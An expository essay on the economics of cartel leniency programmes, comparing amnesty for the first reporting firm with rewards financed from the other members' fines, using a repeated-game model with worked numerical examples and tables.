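# Paying the first cartel member to report, compared with amnesty alone

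## How a cartel holds together without a contract

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree to keep prices high or to share out a market. Most competition laws forbid cartels, and an authority that finds one can fine its members. Cartels are hard to find because the people who know about the agreement profit from it. Many authorities therefore run a leniency programme, which reduces or cancels penalties for members that report. The first member to report is usually offered amnesty, which means the authority cancels its whole fine but pays it nothing. Some economists would also pay that member a reward out of the fines on the others. How much either offer can achieve depends on what holds the cartel together.

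### Why members keep their word

Firms that fix prices cannot sue a partner for breaking their agreement, as they could under a lawful contract, because no court will enforce an illegal agreement and suing would mean confessing. Yet they need protection from each other more than most business partners do. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that every member of a cartel gains by cheating, because it can take business from its partners by secretly offering customers a discount while the others hold to the high price.

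Spagnolo explains in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, a survey of the field, that an illegal agreement has to be self-enforcing, so each member must find it in its own interest to comply. Cartels typically achieve this through a relationship with no fixed end, in which members watch each other's prices and respond to cheating with price cuts of their own. A firm tempted to offer a secret discount must weigh this month's extra sales against the future cartel profits it would lose.

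A cartel is easier to hold together when it can enforce its agreement in court. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker gives the example of prewar Germany, where cartels were legal and could often use the law against members that broke the agreement. Elsewhere, a cartel has to use predatory price-cutting or violence, which hurt the cartel as well as the cheat. Becker therefore predicted that collusion in legal industries would succeed more often in prewar Germany than in the United States, but he did not test this in the essay.

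Cartel members also have to talk a good deal to settle prices, quotas or territories and to check that everyone complies. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005), in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, cite the US Sugar Institute, which needed detailed arrangements to keep its industry cartelised between 1928 and 1936, and the vitamins cartel of the 1990s, whose members communicated frequently to organise production and sales. These dealings leave evidence with every member. Unlike a burglar, who can avoid being seen, a firm in a cartel cannot hide its part from its partners, and Spagnolo regards this as the feature that leniency programmes exploit.

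Firms can sometimes reach high prices without communicating, by following one another's prices, and authorities can do little about it. The European Commission once treated the parallel pricing of woodpulp producers between 1971 and 1981 as evidence of collusion, but the European Court of Justice overruled it. Aubert and colleagues model only collusion that requires communication, and the notation from here on comes from their model.

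### The repeated game

Two identical firms meet in the same market period after period, without end. Each period has three steps.

1. Each firm decides whether to communicate with the other. If either declines, both compete.
2. If they communicate, the exchange leaves hard evidence, which a firm can hide but cannot fake. Each firm then chooses whether to collude, by keeping to the agreement, or to compete. It can also hand the evidence to the authority.
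3. If neither firm reports, the authority audits the industry with probability ρ. An audit always turns up the evidence, and each firm then pays a fine F.

Aubert and colleagues assume that the evidence lasts one period, so the authority can punish firms only for what they did in the current period. Real evidence often lasts longer, but the assumption keeps the analysis simple. When the authority offers nothing in return for a report, no firm reports, because reporting would turn a chance of paying F into a certainty.

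Before any fine, a firm earns πC in a period when both compete and πM when both collude (the M stands for monopoly). A firm that undercuts while the other keeps to the agreement earns πD, which is more than πM. Its victim earns no more than πC, and possibly less. Two differences between these profits matter most:

- the collusive gain, V = πM − πC, is what a member earns per period in the cartel above what it would earn under competition;
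- the undercutting gain, D = πD − πM, is the extra profit, in one period, of a member that breaks the agreed price while the other keeps it.

The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a member gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a profit of 10 next period counts as 9 now, and the same profit a period later counts as 8.1. A profit of 1 in every period, starting next period and continuing forever, is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). That is 1 when δ is 0.5, 9 when δ is 0.9 and 99 when δ is 0.99. A patient member, one with δ near 1, therefore values a lasting cartel at many times the profit it brings in one period.

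The firms sustain their agreement with the threat that if either ever undercuts, both will compete forever after. The threat is credible because competing is a firm's best reply once it expects its rival to compete. No harsher threat is possible in this game, since a firm can always secure πC by competing, whatever the other does. Real cartels sometimes resume colluding after a price war, but assuming the harshest punishment gives the cartel its best chance of survival, which makes the model a demanding test for any policy meant to break it.

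### The condition for survival

A member that colludes in every period expects πM − ρF each time, since the firms go back to colluding even after an audit has caught them. In total this is worth

(πM − ρF)/(1 − δ).

A member that undercuts expects πD − ρF now and πC in every later period, worth

πD − ρF + [δ/(1 − δ)]πC.

The expected fine ρF is in the second sum too, because the undercutting firm took part in the communication and the evidence of it still exists. The cartel survives if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Subtracting πM − ρF from both removes this period's expected fine from the comparison altogether, and what remains is the condition for a cartel to hold together when there is no leniency programme:

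**D ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)](V − ρF)**

The left side is the one-off gain from undercutting. The right side is the value today of all the future collusion that undercutting would destroy, minus the fines the member would expect to pay. Fines affect only the right side, by making future collusion less valuable. They don't increase the immediate gain from undercutting, a gap that amnesty partly fills.

Solving for δ gives the critical discount factor, the value above which a cartel can hold together:

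**δ = D/(D + V − ρF)**

A policy that raises this number breaks more cartels.

Suppose V = 10, D = 10, ρ = 0.1 and F = 30. These values roughly fit two sellers of the same product for whom competition would drive profit to zero. They split the market and earn 10 each, but a seller that slightly undercuts the other takes nearly the whole 20. The authority finds the cartel in one period out of ten on average, and the fine is three times the collusive gain, so the expected fine is 3 per period. The critical discount factor is 10/(10 + 10 − 3) = 10/17, or about 0.59. Without enforcement it would be 10/20 = 0.50. Enforcement therefore breaks only those cartels whose members have a δ between 0.50 and 0.59.

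That is a narrow range of cases, and probably not the most important one. A firm that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year has a δ of about 0.91 if its rival takes a year to notice and respond to a price cut, and above 0.99 if the rival responds within a month. The table keeps the audit probability at 0.1 and shows how the cartel fares at different values of δ, and the fine an authority would have to exceed to break it.

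| δ | Value of future collusion when F = 30 | Gain from undercutting | Does the cartel survive? | Fine above which it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7 | 10 | No | 0 |
| 0.60 | 10.5 | 10 | Yes | 33.3 |
| 0.90 | 63 | 10 | Yes | 88.9 |
| 0.99 | 693 | 10 | Yes | 99.0 |

A fine above 100 would make the cartel unprofitable, since the expected fine would exceed the collusive gain. Spagnolo separates this participation constraint (joining the cartel must be worthwhile) from the incentive constraint (keeping to the agreement once inside must be worthwhile). A cartel needs to satisfy both, so an authority only has to break one. Spagnolo mainly argues that leniency and rewards can break the incentive constraint with penalties far too small to make joining unprofitable. Fines alone can do this when members are impatient, but not when they are patient. At a δ of 0.99, the authority needs a fine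 of 99 to make members cheat, which is almost as large as the fine of 100 that would have kept them from forming the cartel at all.

### Programmes that forgive

The United States introduced the first leniency programme for cartel members in 1978. The Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice could decline to prosecute a firm that reported before an investigation had begun, but it had discretion to refuse, and very few firms applied. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Chief Announces Two Policy Changes* (1993) assured firms that they would not be prosecuted if they came forward in time and met the conditions, and opened a second route for some that came forward later. The European Union's 1996 programme left firms unsure how large a reduction they would get, so in 2002 the European Commission revised it to give almost automatic immunity from fines to the first member with valuable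 information. According to Spagnolo, applications rose about tenfold after each revision. However, fines were also rising steeply in those years, and the number of applications does not measure how many cartels never formed, since a programme that deterred every cartel would receive no applications.

Neither the American nor the European leniency programme pays firms for reporting a cartel. Under *7-3.000*, the criminal enforcement chapter of the Department of Justice's manual, a successful applicant escapes criminal charges but must use its best efforts to compensate the victims, so reporting can still cost it a good deal. According to the European Commission's *Leniency* page, the first firm to report receives full immunity from fines, and later applicants receive reductions of at most 50 per cent. In the vitamins case, the Commission fined Hoffmann-La Roche €462 million in 2001, while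 Rhône-Poulenc, which had reported the cartel, received full immunity but no share of that fine.

### The idea of paying

The case for paying grew out of the broader question of how a state can deter crime cheaply. Becker treated the offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. Catching offenders costs money, whereas a fine only transfers it. If offenders respond only to the expected fine, the state can therefore save money by catching fewer of them and fining each one more. But even an infinite fine deters nobody if there is no chance of being caught, so the state must always spend something on detection.

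*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that an authority can spend less on enforcement by letting offenders confess and pay a sure fine equal to the fine they would otherwise expect. In the example above, a firm facing a 0.1 chance of a fine of 30 would confess if the fine for confessing were 3. Deterrence is unchanged because breaking the law is no more profitable than before, and the authority no longer has to investigate those who have confessed.

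But the offender in this model acts alone and offends once. A cartel member that confesses exposes its partners and gives up its share of all future profits from collusion, which was worth 63 in the example with δ = 0.9. A discount that only matches the expected fine does not compensate for that loss.

Motta and Polo (1999), in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution*, applied the analysis to cartels. In their model, a competition authority divides a fixed budget between opening investigations and proving its cases. Lower fines for firms that cooperate weaken deterrence by making collusion cheaper, but they also shorten investigations and free money for new ones. Motta and Polo concluded that the second effect outweighs the first when the budget is tight, and that an authority with ample resources would do better without leniency. They did not analyze paying firms to report, and in the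 version published in 2003 they dismissed rewards for firms that have colluded as "generally politically unfeasible".

The remark was a comment on *Optimal Leniency Programs* (Spagnolo 2000), which had built on their 1999 version and let the reporting firm's fine fall below zero. Spagnolo contrasted "moderate" programmes, which at most cancel the fine, with "courageous" ones, which give the first reporter the fines that the others pay. Spagnolo argued that courageous programmes could deter cartels completely and at no cost. If the fines are high enough, though still finite, no member dares to rely on the others, and the authority need not inspect anyone. That would remove the limit in Becker's scheme. Spagnolo admits to having "strong views" on the subject, and the result does depend on the size of the fines. In the game of Aubert and colleagues, the reward needed to tempt a member to report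 grows without bound as δ approaches 1, while the money available for it is limited to what the other members can be made to pay.

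## What amnesty changes and where it stops working

Without amnesty, a member that undercuts its partners can still be fined for its part in the agreement. Amnesty lets it hand over the evidence at the moment it cuts its price and pay no fine. Either reporting or undercutting would end its future profits from the cartel, so it gives up no more of them by doing both.

In the game of Aubert and colleagues, undercutting and reporting is worth

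πD + [δ/(1 − δ)]πC,

which is ρF more than undercutting was worth before. The value of staying in the cartel does not change. No member reports while the agreement holds, so each still expects to pay ρF per period. The cartel now survives if

**D + ρF ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)](V − ρF)**

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and cancelling the terms in δρF leaves D + ρF ≤ δ(D + V), so the critical discount factor under amnesty is

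**δ = (D + ρF)/(D + V)**

In the running example, with V = 10, D = 10 and an expected fine of 3, amnesty raises the minimum δ needed to sustain a cartel from 0.59 to 13/20, or 0.65. It therefore breaks cartels whose members have a δ between 0.59 and 0.65, which survive under full fines.

A partial discount may have no effect. A member that undercuts will report only if the reduced fine is below the fine it expects from staying silent. In the example, the expected fine is 3, so the discount must be more than 90 per cent. If the authority only halved the fine, the member would stay silent, because reporting would mean a certain fine of 15 instead of an expected fine of 3.

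Aubert and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that amnesty breaks up an otherwise stable cartel only if the value of future collusion lies between D and D + ρF, which in the example is between 10 and 13. At a δ of 0.6 that value is 10.5, and amnesty works. At 0.9 it is 63, far more than the 13 a member gains by undercutting and reporting, so amnesty fails. The range is only as wide as the expected fine, ρF, so amnesty matters only where the expected fine is large and the cartel is already fragile.

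The next table gives the fine an authority would have to exceed to break the cartel, with the audit probability still at 0.1.

| δ | Without amnesty | With amnesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 33.3 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 88.9 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 99.0 | 98 |

The fine needed with amnesty is always δ times the fine needed without it. Amnesty therefore reduces the fine considerably when members are impatient, but by only 1 per cent when their δ is 0.99.

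If the authority never audits, ρ is zero and both formulas reduce to D/(D + V), or 0.50 in the example. Amnesty then changes nothing, however high the fine, because it forgives a penalty the member never expected to pay. In this model, an authority can't substitute amnesty for finding cartels itself.

### Punishment and distrust

In 2000 Spagnolo went further, arguing that programmes which only reduce or cancel the fine could not affect organised crime. That version of the model followed Motta and Polo in assuming that the authority cannot convict a member that has undercut the others, so such a member has no fine for amnesty to cancel. Spagnolo later dropped the assumption as unrealistic. The revised paper, *Divide et Impera* (2004), recognises that amnesty can spare such a member the fine and argues that it can also protect the member from its partners' revenge.

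This protection matters where a cartel can punish a cheat more harshly than by competing forever. Its members might, for example, fight a short, ruinous price war and then collude again. The cheat accepts its losses in the war only because cartel profits will return afterwards. If the cheat reports and the authority treats repeat offenders more severely, those later profits are worth less, so its partners can no longer make it accept such heavy losses. In the game of Aubert and colleagues, competing forever is already the harshest punishment, so this effect does not arise.

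Distrust is a more general problem for cartels. A cartel meets the survival condition if each member would keep its word when sure that its partner would too. A real member can't be sure, and under amnesty it loses much more if it trusts a partner that breaks its word. The table below shows what one member of the two-firm cartel can expect in total when δ is 0.75, which is high enough for the cartel to survive under either rule.

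| Rule | Member's choice | Partner keeps its word | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No amnesty | Keep its word | 28 | −3 |
| No amnesty | Undercut | 17 | 7 |
| Amnesty | Keep its word | 28 | −30 |
| Amnesty | Undercut and report | 20 | −5 |

Under amnesty, cheating includes reporting, so a member that keeps its word while its partner cheats sells nothing and is certain to pay the whole fine of 30. If both cheat, they split the market and each has an even chance of reporting first, so each expects 10 in profit minus 15 in fines. Under both rules, each member does best by doing what its partner does, so the game has two equilibria, one in which both keep their word and one in which both cheat. Which one they reach depends on what the members believe about each other.

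John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance for such cases. In a symmetric game with two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one a player would pick if the other were equally likely to make either choice. Without amnesty, a member does better by keeping to the agreement if it thinks its partner is at least 48 per cent likely to do the same, so collusion is narrowly risk-dominant. Amnesty raises that threshold to 76 per cent, which makes cheating risk-dominant.

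This effect does not depend on audits, unlike the escape from the expected fine. Suppose the authority never audits and δ is 0.9. With amnesty, cheating becomes the safer choice once the fine exceeds 140, even though amnesty has no effect in that case under Proposition 1. *Trust and Deterrence*, by Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, found a similar result in the laboratory, where high fines combined with amnesty deterred strongly even when the chance of detection was zero.

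But patience weakens this effect too. With audits and a fine of 30, the confidence a member needs to collude under amnesty falls from 76 per cent at a δ of 0.75 to 33 per cent at 0.9 and 4 per cent at 0.99. Without audits, the fine at which collusion stops being risk dominant rises from 140 at a δ of 0.9 to 1,940 at 0.99. Risk dominance is also only a prediction about which equilibrium people will choose. Partners who have dealt with each other for years may be confident enough to collude anyway.

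### When the risk of conviction changes

In the models so far, the chance of conviction is constant. A cartel that was worth forming is then never worth reporting later, so no cartel in these models uses the leniency programme, although many real cartels have. *Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs* (Harrington, 2008) explains this by letting the risk vary. In any period the authority may open an investigation, and the members then learn how likely it is to convict them without a confession. They collude while that chance is low and stop once it passes a certain level. If it is high enough, they all apply for leniency, though only the first can receive it.

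Harrington finds that a more generous programme has three effects. Suppose a cartel has three members, the fine is 30, and the authority moves from forgiving half of the first applicant's fine to forgiving all of it.

- **Deviator amnesty effect.** A member that undercuts and reports now pays nothing instead of 15. Cheating becomes more attractive, as in the threshold above.
- **Cartel amnesty effect.** Suppose the members have stopped colluding because the chance of conviction has reached 0.9. They all apply under either programme, and each has a one-in-three chance of being first. The expected fine falls from 25 to 20. Members foresee this cheaper way out, which makes colluding more attractive.
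- **Race to the courthouse effect.** Suppose instead that they stopped when the chance was 0.4. Under the half discount, a lone applicant would pay 15, while silence costs each member 12 on average, so all can stay silent. Under full amnesty a lone applicant pays nothing, so all of them rush to apply and each expects to pay 20. The more generous programme has raised the expected fine, which makes colluding less attractive.

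The deviator effect outweighs the cartel effect because a cheat receives the whole reduction now, while a loyal member has only a one-in-three chance of receiving it later, if at all. The balance between the other two effects depends on how often the authority has a strong case. Harrington shows that full amnesty is best if strong cases are rarer than weak ones, a condition that seems realistic. In a contrived example where investigations most often led to near-certain conviction, the best policy made the first applicant pay 57 per cent of the fine, but it hardly did better than full amnesty. Full amnesty was best in all 27 less extreme combinations of assumptions. Harrington also finds that the authority should forgive only the first applicant, because reductions for later ones would mostly benefit members that had stayed loyal to the cartel.

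These results concern how soon an existing cartel collapses. They don't show that amnesty stops cartels from forming. Harrington also proves that a cartel can hold together at any level of leniency, even full amnesty, if investigations are rare enough and its members are patient enough.

### The case that leniency is second best

Motta and Polo found leniency worthwhile only for an authority with a tight budget. In their model, every firm that confesses during a review of its industry gets the reduced fine, and the best such programme sets that fine at zero. Cartel members can therefore agree in advance to collude, confess together whenever the authority reviews their industry, and then resume colluding.

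The profits and fine of the running example show how leniency can backfire. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the authority proves every case it opens. With full fines and no leniency, the authority must review the industry in more than 42 per cent of periods to break the cartel. With full leniency, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, because members that confess lose only one period's collusive gain. If the authority can review the industry in only half of all periods, offering full leniency would therefore allow a cartel that it would otherwise prevent.

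Few authorities could afford that many reviews, so Motta and Polo still recommend leniency as a second-best instrument that saves on investigations.

Their conclusion depends on some strong assumptions. The authority cannot fine a member that has undercut the others, so Harrington's deviator effect disappears and amnesty cannot encourage cheating. All the members that confess get the discount, so members that confess together pay no fine. If only the first applicant qualified, two members confessing together would each expect to pay 15. The budget argument is harder to dismiss, since neither Harrington nor Aubert and colleagues count the cost of investigations.

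The same model implies that amnesty is useless if a firm can claim it only before an investigation opens. Until then, nothing has changed since the members decided to collude, so they have no reason to confess. Motta and Polo cite as support the rise in American applications after the 1993 reform, which extended leniency to firms already under investigation. But the reform also made amnesty automatic for firms that came forward before an investigation, so either change, or both, could explain the rise. Spagnolo attributes the model's result to its assumption that a member that cheats on the cartel cannot be fined. If the authority can fine that member, amnesty offered before an investigation does give members a reason to cheat, within the limits of Proposition 1.

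### Cartels that choose how far to collude

Most of these models let firms choose only between full collusion and none. In *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion*, Emons (2020) lets two firms choose the share of their markets in which to collude. A larger share brings more profit but also raises the fine and the chance that an investigation succeeds.

Suppose that colluding in every market would earn each firm 10 per period, and that the authority investigates in one period out of three. If the firms collude in a share s of their markets, an investigation succeeds with probability s, and the fine is 30s. Each firm then expects to earn 10s − 10s² per period, which is highest when s is one half. The threat of fines alone therefore keeps the firms from colluding in half of their markets.

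Amnesty matters only if the temptation to cheat would force the cartel members below the 50 per cent share they want. At a δ of 0.6, the largest share they can sustain is a third without amnesty and a fifth when the authority offers amnesty for reports made before an investigation. At a δ of 0.9, they could sustain 80 per cent even with amnesty, so amnesty changes nothing.

Amnesty still has no effect on sufficiently patient firms when Emons also assumes that firms avoid any agreement in which cheating is the safer choice. At a δ of 0.9, the share they can sustain in the example falls from 80 to 55 per cent, which is still more than the 50 per cent they want. Amnesty that is also open to firms under investigation can increase collusion if the firms confess together each time, though Emons notes that simultaneous confessions are rare in practice.

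### Reporting as a threat

Amnesty can also help a cartel by giving its members a new way to punish each other. *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (Buccirossi and Spagnolo, 2005) studies a bribe paid for a favour, in a deal that the two sides expect to make only once. As an illustration, suppose an entrepreneur has an investment worth 100 that needs an illegal permit, and an official will grant the permit for a bribe of 40. They keep evidence of the deal, which an audit will find with a probability of 0.1. If it does, each pays a fine of 50 and loses whatever they gained from the deal. The exchange has three steps.

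1. The entrepreneur pays the bribe.
2. The official grants the permit, does nothing, or reports the deal.
3. If the official has not reported, the entrepreneur either reports or stays silent.

Without leniency the deal fails. If the official takes the money and does nothing, the entrepreneur would be fined 50 for certain by reporting it, but only 5 on average by staying silent. The entrepreneur would therefore stay silent, and the official can safely cheat. Knowing this, the entrepreneur never pays the official.

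With amnesty, an entrepreneur who reports pays no fine, so the threat to report a cheating official becomes credible. The evidence works like a hostage, because its only value to the holder is that it can hurt the other side. An official who takes the bribe and does nothing now loses the bribe and pays 50, and one who reports first keeps nothing. Granting the permit is worth 31 on average, so the official grants it. The entrepreneur then has good reason to stay silent, because the investment is worth 85 after allowing for the risk of an audit. Amnesty therefore makes possible a crime that would fail without it, and that would fail even if nobody enforced the law.

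Spagnolo (2000), in *Self-Defeating Antitrust Laws*, applies the argument to cartels and finds that amnesty can enforce collusion even among firms that meet only once. The danger is greatest in large auctions for public contracts. Procurement rules often require the authority to annul a rigged auction and run it again, so a firm that undercuts the others and reports the cartel loses the contract it has just won. If it undercuts without reporting, the others report it. In ordinary markets with many small buyers, the threat of being reported is weaker, because a cheat can take a little business from its partners and leave them enough profit that they prefer not to report. The threat is absent from the game of Aubert and colleagues, where the evidence expires at the end of each period, before a betrayed partner can use it.

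An authority could remove the threat by making leniency less generous. In the bribery example, the reduced fine for a member that reports would have to be more than 5. But if the reduced fine is higher than the expected fine, a member of a lasting cartel has no reason to undercut and report, so the authority would lose the main benefit of amnesty.

A large enough reward removes the threat without that loss. Threatening to report is useful only if the person making the threat can believably promise to stay silent once the other side delivers. If the authority offered the entrepreneur more than 85 to report, the entrepreneur would do so even after receiving the permit, so the official would have no reason to grant it. Offering the official more than about 72 would also work, since that is the most the official could expect to gain from any bribe the entrepreneur would pay. Offering either of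 them 20 would not stop the deal, because both would still earn more by going through with it.

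## How a reward paid from the other members' fines works

At a δ of 0.9, a member that reports the cartel in the running example gives up future collusion worth 63. Under amnesty it gains only 13: 10 from undercutting its partner and 3 from the fine it no longer expects to pay. A cash reward can make up the difference.

### The smallest reward that breaks a cartel

Suppose the authority cancels the fine of the first member that reports and also pays it R. A member that reports will undercut its partner in the same period, since the cartel is over either way. It earns

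πD + R + [δ/(1 − δ)]πC,

which is R more than under amnesty. Staying loyal is still worth (πM − ρF)/(1 − δ), so the cartel survives if

**D + ρF + R ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)](V − ρF)**

The left side now adds up everything a member gains by cheating: extra sales, an escape from the expected fine, and the reward. Aubert and colleagues rearrange this condition in Lemma 1 to find the smallest reward that makes reporting worthwhile:

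**R = [δ/(1 − δ)](V − ρF) − (D + ρF)**

They assume that the authority watches an industry closely after a report, which stops members from taking turns to collect the reward.

Aubert and colleagues give no numerical examples, but their formula applies directly to the running example. With V = 10, D = 10, ρ = 0.1, F = 30 and δ = 0.9, the smallest reward is 63 − 13 = 50.

| δ | Value of future collusion | Smallest reward |
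|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10.5 | None needed |
| 0.80 | 28 | 15 |
| 0.90 | 63 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 133 | 120 |
| 0.99 | 693 | 680 |

When δ is 0.6, the formula gives −2.5. The member would report even if the authority charged it up to 2.5, so amnesty alone is more than enough.

These figures depend only slightly on whether a member that undercuts can still report its partner. Motta and Polo assumed that it could not, so a member would have to choose between taking its partner's customers and taking the reward. Aubert and colleagues show that the reward would then have to be larger by D, which makes it 60 instead of 50 at a δ of 0.9.

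The authority should offer the reward only for reports that arrive before it audits the industry. After a successful audit, it already has the evidence. Once the danger of an audit has passed, reporting no longer spares a member an expected fine, so the member would want a larger reward.

### How far the reward raises the threshold

In a cartel of two, a fines-financed reward can be no larger than the partner's fine. To see which cartels it would break, multiply both sides of the survival condition by 1 − δ and collect the terms in δ. The critical discount factor with a reward is

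**δ = (D + ρF + R)/(D + V + R)**

With R = F = 30, the threshold with the reward is 43/50, or 0.86, compared with 0.65 under amnesty. The reward therefore breaks cartels whose members have a δ between 0.65 and 0.86, which would survive under amnesty. If the authority doubles the fine to 60, the threshold is 0.80 under amnesty and 0.95 with the reward.

The reward is so much stronger than amnesty alone because the member that reports collects its partner's entire fine with certainty. Under amnesty alone, it saves only the fine it expected to pay, which is a tenth of the actual fine, so raising the fine by 10 adds 1 to its gain from reporting. With the reward, the same increase adds 11. To reach a threshold of 0.86 through amnesty alone, the authority would need a fine of 72.

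As with amnesty, no member in this model would ever report a cartel formed after the authority announced the reward. Spagnolo points out that small shocks to the discount factor (δ) can produce reports without changing much else. Suppose both members start with a δ of 0.9, then one runs short of cash and its δ falls to 0.8. Under amnesty alone it keeps colluding, but if the authority offers a reward of 30 it reports, because at that δ a reward of 15 would have been enough.

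### Why a larger cartel pays a larger reward

In a cartel of N members, the one that reports can collect the fines of the other N − 1. Aubert and colleagues model only two firms, but their condition has the same form with more firms. Suppose four sellers share the market that two shared before. Each earns 5 per period from colluding instead of 10 (V = 5), and a seller that undercuts the others takes the remaining 15 (D = 15). If each firm's fine is still 30, the reward can be as large as 90. The critical discount factor is then 18/20, or 0.90, under amnesty alone and 108/110, or 0.98, with the reward.

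Much of the difference from the two-firm cartel is unrelated to the reward. Each of the four firms has less to lose when the cartel ends and more to gain by undercutting, which is why the threshold is 0.90 under amnesty alone. The total of the fines has also doubled, from 60 to 120, although the market is the same size. If the authority instead kept each fine at three times the collusive gain, the four firms would pay 15 each and the total would stay at 60. The threshold would then be about 0.83 under amnesty and 0.95 with a reward of 45. Even then, the reward would be larger than in the two-firm cartel, because the member that reports collects three quarters of the total instead of half.

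The authority gets the most from this money by giving all of it to one member. In Spagnolo's 2000 paper, the best programme makes the first reporter the "residual claimant" of the other members' fines whenever it is costly to finance rewards. The later survey describes the problem as the reverse of funding a public good, such as a lighthouse, where the group has to stop each member from leaving the others to pay. An authority facing a cartel wants members to put their own interests ahead of the group's, so it should make the gap between those interests as wide as possible.

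The United States grants leniency only to the first firm to report, but the European Commission also reduces the fines of later applicants. Each reduction would leave less money for the first firm's reward. If the partner in the two-firm example halved its fine by cooperating, the reward would be 15 and the threshold would fall from 0.86 to 0.80.

### Whether a reward can break any cartel

If the authority knows the members' discount factor, δ, and can set the reward to match, it can break any cartel with δ below 1, because the formula in Lemma 1 gives a finite reward. Aubert and colleagues note that this reward goes to infinity as δ approaches 1. In the running example, it is 680 at a δ of 0.99 and 6,980 at 0.999. If the authority has to announce one reward in advance for every cartel, a sufficiently patient cartel will survive.

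Rewriting the threshold shows why. The distance between the critical discount factor and 1 is

**(V − ρF)/(D + V + R)**

A larger reward increases the denominator, so the distance shrinks, but no finite reward reduces it to zero. The distance is 0.14 with R = 30 and 0.01 with R = 680. It reaches zero only when the expected fine ρF is as large as the collusive gain V. In the example this takes a fine of 100, which would deter every cartel without a reward.

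Spagnolo's own statements of the result concern the size of the fines and do not mention the discount factor. In 2000, Spagnolo wrote that rewards "may completely and costlessly deter" organised crime. The abstract of the 2003 version of *Divide et Impera* drops the "may" and sets no condition on the fines. The 2004 abstract adds that the programme works "with finitely high fines", and the survey refers to "high enough finite fines". These last two statements imply that some finite fine will be enough, but not that the same fine will be enough for every cartel.

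Read this way, the result also holds in the game of Aubert and colleagues. For any δ below 1, some finite fine will finance a reward large enough to break the cartel. But in that game, no single reward breaks cartels at every level of patience.

An authority cannot observe a firm's discount factor, δ, which measures how patient the firm is, and the law usually sets the limits on fines long before a cartel forms. The authority would therefore have to choose a reward that works for the range of patience it expects, and accept that some cartels will fall outside that range.

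### Deterrence without inspections

Spagnolo says the result achieves the first best, economists' term for the best possible outcome without constraints. The 2003 abstract defines it as "complete and costless deterrence", meaning that no cartels form and the authority spends nothing looking for them.

Becker's scheme cannot deter offences if nobody looks for them, because the expected fine is then zero. Amnesty has the same weakness in the game of Aubert and colleagues.

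A reward does not depend on the expected fine. If the authority never audits, so that ρ = 0, the cartel survives if

**D + R ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)]V**

In the running example, at a δ of 0.95, future collusion is worth 190 and undercutting brings in 10, so a reward above 180 breaks the cartel. If the partner's fine has to finance the reward, that fine must also be above 180, or above 980 at a δ of 0.99. Amnesty alone fails at both values of δ, however large the fine.

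The table gives the fine an authority must exceed to break the two-firm cartel if it audits in one period out of ten and if it never audits.

| δ | Amnesty, audits | Reward, audits | Amnesty, no audits | Reward, no audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 4 | No fine is enough | 5 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 40 | No fine is enough | 80 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 60 | No fine is enough | 180 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 89 | No fine is enough | 980 |

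At a δ of 0.9, a reward with no audits works at the same fine as amnesty with audits, so the authority could in principle stop looking for such cartels without raising the fine. If members are more patient, it would need a much higher fine to make up for the missing audits. At a δ of 0.99, giving up audits raises the necessary fine from 89 to 980.

A cartel member already has evidence against the others, so the authority only has to make it worth handing over. If the threat of being reported stops cartels from forming, the authority collects no fines and pays no rewards. Spagnolo notes, however, that models of this kind predict reports from cartels that already exist when the authority introduces the scheme, and the other members' fines would then cover the rewards.

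The scheme is not entirely "costless", because the authority still has to pay to check the evidence and prove the case. Firms must also believe that it will do both, so it would probably still need an investigations department.

Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, study groups that do harm through a short-term activity, where each member's discount depends on the order in which members confess. They find that the resulting race to confess can achieve the socially best deterrence at zero cost, as long as the harm to outsiders is not too high. But members of such a group have few future profits to lose by confessing. In a cartel, those profits are most of what keeps members silent, and they are why the smallest reward grows with δ.

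### How a reward adds to distrust

The thresholds so far assume that a member is sure its partner will keep its word. Like amnesty, a reward can also break up a cartel by making it too risky for members to trust each other.

The two-firm cartel with a δ of 0.9 and a fine of 30 meets the survival condition even when the authority offers the partner's fine as a reward, because a member would need 50 to report and the authority can offer only 30. The table shows the total one member can expect.

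| Rule | Member's choice | Partner keeps its word | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty | Keep its word | 70 | −30 |
| Amnesty | Undercut and report | 20 | −5 |
| Reward | Keep its word | 70 | −30 |
| Reward | Undercut and report | 50 | 10 |

If the partner is loyal, a member that cheats is certain to collect the reward, which adds 30 to its payoff. If both cheat, each has an even chance of reporting first, so the reward adds 15 on average. Under amnesty alone, a member does better by staying loyal if it thinks its partner is at least 33 per cent likely to do the same. The reward raises this threshold to 67 per cent, which makes cheating the risk-dominant choice. Two firms that barely know each other would probably not form this cartel, although two that trusted each other completely could still sustain it.

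Cheating is the safer (risk-dominant) choice up to a δ of 0.84 under amnesty alone and 0.92 with the reward. When the authority never audits, the fine needed to make cheating safer is exactly a quarter as large with the reward as under amnesty alone. At a δ of 0.9, the fine must exceed 35 with the reward, compared with 140 under amnesty alone. At 0.99, it must exceed 485, compared with 1,940. The effect still weakens as members become more patient, and no single fine makes cheating the safer choice at every δ.

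### How large the fines would have to be

The law and firms' ability to pay limit fines, so a reward is practical only if the fine it requires is within those limits. The examples above misrepresent very patient cartels because they keep the chance of an audit at 0.1 per period for every δ. A firm often has a δ near 1 because its rivals respond quickly to a price cut, which makes each period short, so the chance of an audit in each period should also be small.

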